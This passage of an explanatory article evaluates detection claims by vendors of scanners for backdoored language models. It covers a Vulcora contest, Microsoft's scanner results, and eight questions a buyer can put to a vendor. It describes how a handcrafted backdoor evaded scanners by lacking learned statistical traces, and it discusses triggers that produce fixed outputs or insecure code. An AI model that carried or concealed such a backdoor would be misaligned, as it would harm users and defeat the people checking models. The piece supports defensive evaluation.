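One backdoored model isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. The ranking result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a scanner that ordered the seven models at random would put at least one clean model above the backdoored one six times out of seven. In a reply to the announcement, one reader called such a detector "anti-correlated" and worse than having no scanner. That would be true only if the scanner consistently ranked backdoored models low, which one example can't show. The reader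 also asked Vulcora to publish each scanner's scores for all seven models, which would be much more useful than the summary.

The backdoor that the scanners missed also differs from typical learned backdoors. Vulcora writes that only the exact trigger works and that the model has to run at full 32-bit precision, because lower precision breaks the mechanism. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples often respond to partial triggers and don't usually need such exact arithmetic. Vulcora itself thinks the scanners failed because they look for statistical traces of learning, which its backdoor doesn't have. The result is therefore a good counterexample to any claim that a scanner detects all backdoors, but it provides little evidence about how well scanners detect learned ones.

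A simpler check, comparing file sizes, might have raised suspicion about all seven models. They were versions of SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which has about 135 million parameters and should take up about 540 MB at 32-bit precision. Each file was about 861 MB, which suggests that Vulcora had added to the network. A user who expected an ordinary fine-tune could have asked Vulcora to explain the difference, though file size couldn't have shown which of the seven had the backdoor.

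The contest ended in July 2026, when Vulcora published the answer as planned. In the title of its closing article, Vulcora called the backdoored model the least suspicious of the seven. A scanner that ranked the models at random would put it last one time in seven. On its Hugging Face page, the company announced the end of the contest without mentioning a winner. Even if nobody won, that would be only modest evidence that the trigger was hard to find, because the prize doubled every day and reached its full value only at the end.

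### Questions for a vendor

These cases suggest eight questions that a buyer can ask:

1. Does the tool look for dangerous code and settings in the file, or for behavior learned in the weights? If it looks for learned behavior, which kinds of backdoor did the vendor test?
2. Which file formats, model types and model sizes did the test include?
3. How many compromised models were there, who made them, and how many did the tool flag?
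4. How many clean models were there, how similar are they to the ones the buyer will scan, and who decided that they were clean?
5. Did the vendor fix the threshold and other settings before seeing the test results?
6. What does the tool report when it can't scan a file, and how did such files affect the score?
7. Has anyone tested it against an informed attacker?
8. Has anyone outside the company repeated the test, preferably on models that the developers had never seen?

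A vendor's detection claim may cover only some kinds of model, and a buyer can check this before looking at any numbers. CrowdStrike, for example, describes its November 2026 method as a way to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. A company that mostly downloads complete models would need to know whether the method also works on those.

### Checking Microsoft's claim

When Microsoft announced its scanner in February 2026, it wrote that the scanner "is effective and maintains a low false-positive rate". Microsoft also published a paper with enough detail for a buyer to answer most of the eight questions.

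The scanner looks for learned backdoors, not malware, and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoors, such as ownership fingerprints. It might therefore also miss a malicious backdoor built like a fingerprint.

Microsoft tested the scanner only on language models. The announcement gives a range of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but only 4 of the 47 backdoored models had more than 8 billion, according to the results Bullwinkel and colleagues report for each model family. The scanner detected all four, whose backdoors produced fixed outputs. The team tested backdoors that produce insecure code on only two base models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer scanning a 70-billion-parameter coding model would be using the scanner well outside the tested range.

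Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The detection rate for insecure-code backdoors was 5 of 6. Even if those six models were a random sample of such backdoors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. They weren't a random sample, since they all had the same trigger.

The "low false-positive rate" is based on 13 clean models. The scanner flagged none of them, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. Microsoft describes testing open-source models "in their clean form" and after adding backdoors, so the clean ones were apparently ordinary published models. A company scanning fine-tunes made by strangers would encounter more unusual but harmless habits, and this test doesn't measure how often the scanner would flag them.

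The threshold for fixed outputs probably made little difference. The five models the scanner missed had similarity changes close to zero, so a somewhat lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. The choice of final test matters more, so a buyer needs to ask whether a product based on this research runs both the fixed-output test and the insecure-code test on every model, and whether the false positive rate covers both tests.

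Unfinished scans don't appear to have inflated the results, since the paper counts a result for all 47 backdoored models. BAIT did not finish on Gemma, and the team recorded this as a missing result rather than as zero detections.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test an informed attacker. Outside evidence is also limited. Haselhorst and colleagues got poor results when they tested the scanner's premise, but didn't run the whole scanner. A full replication would be valuable because BAIT and ICLScan both did worse in Microsoft's tests than in their developers' own.

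To its credit, Microsoft published most of these limitations and recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defense "rather than a silver bullet". In Microsoft's own tests, the scanner flagged 41 of 47 language models that had one of two fixed-trigger backdoors, and none of 13 clean models. Its headline claim would be much more informative if it gave these results instead of saying "low", because buyers could then compare them with another vendor's results.
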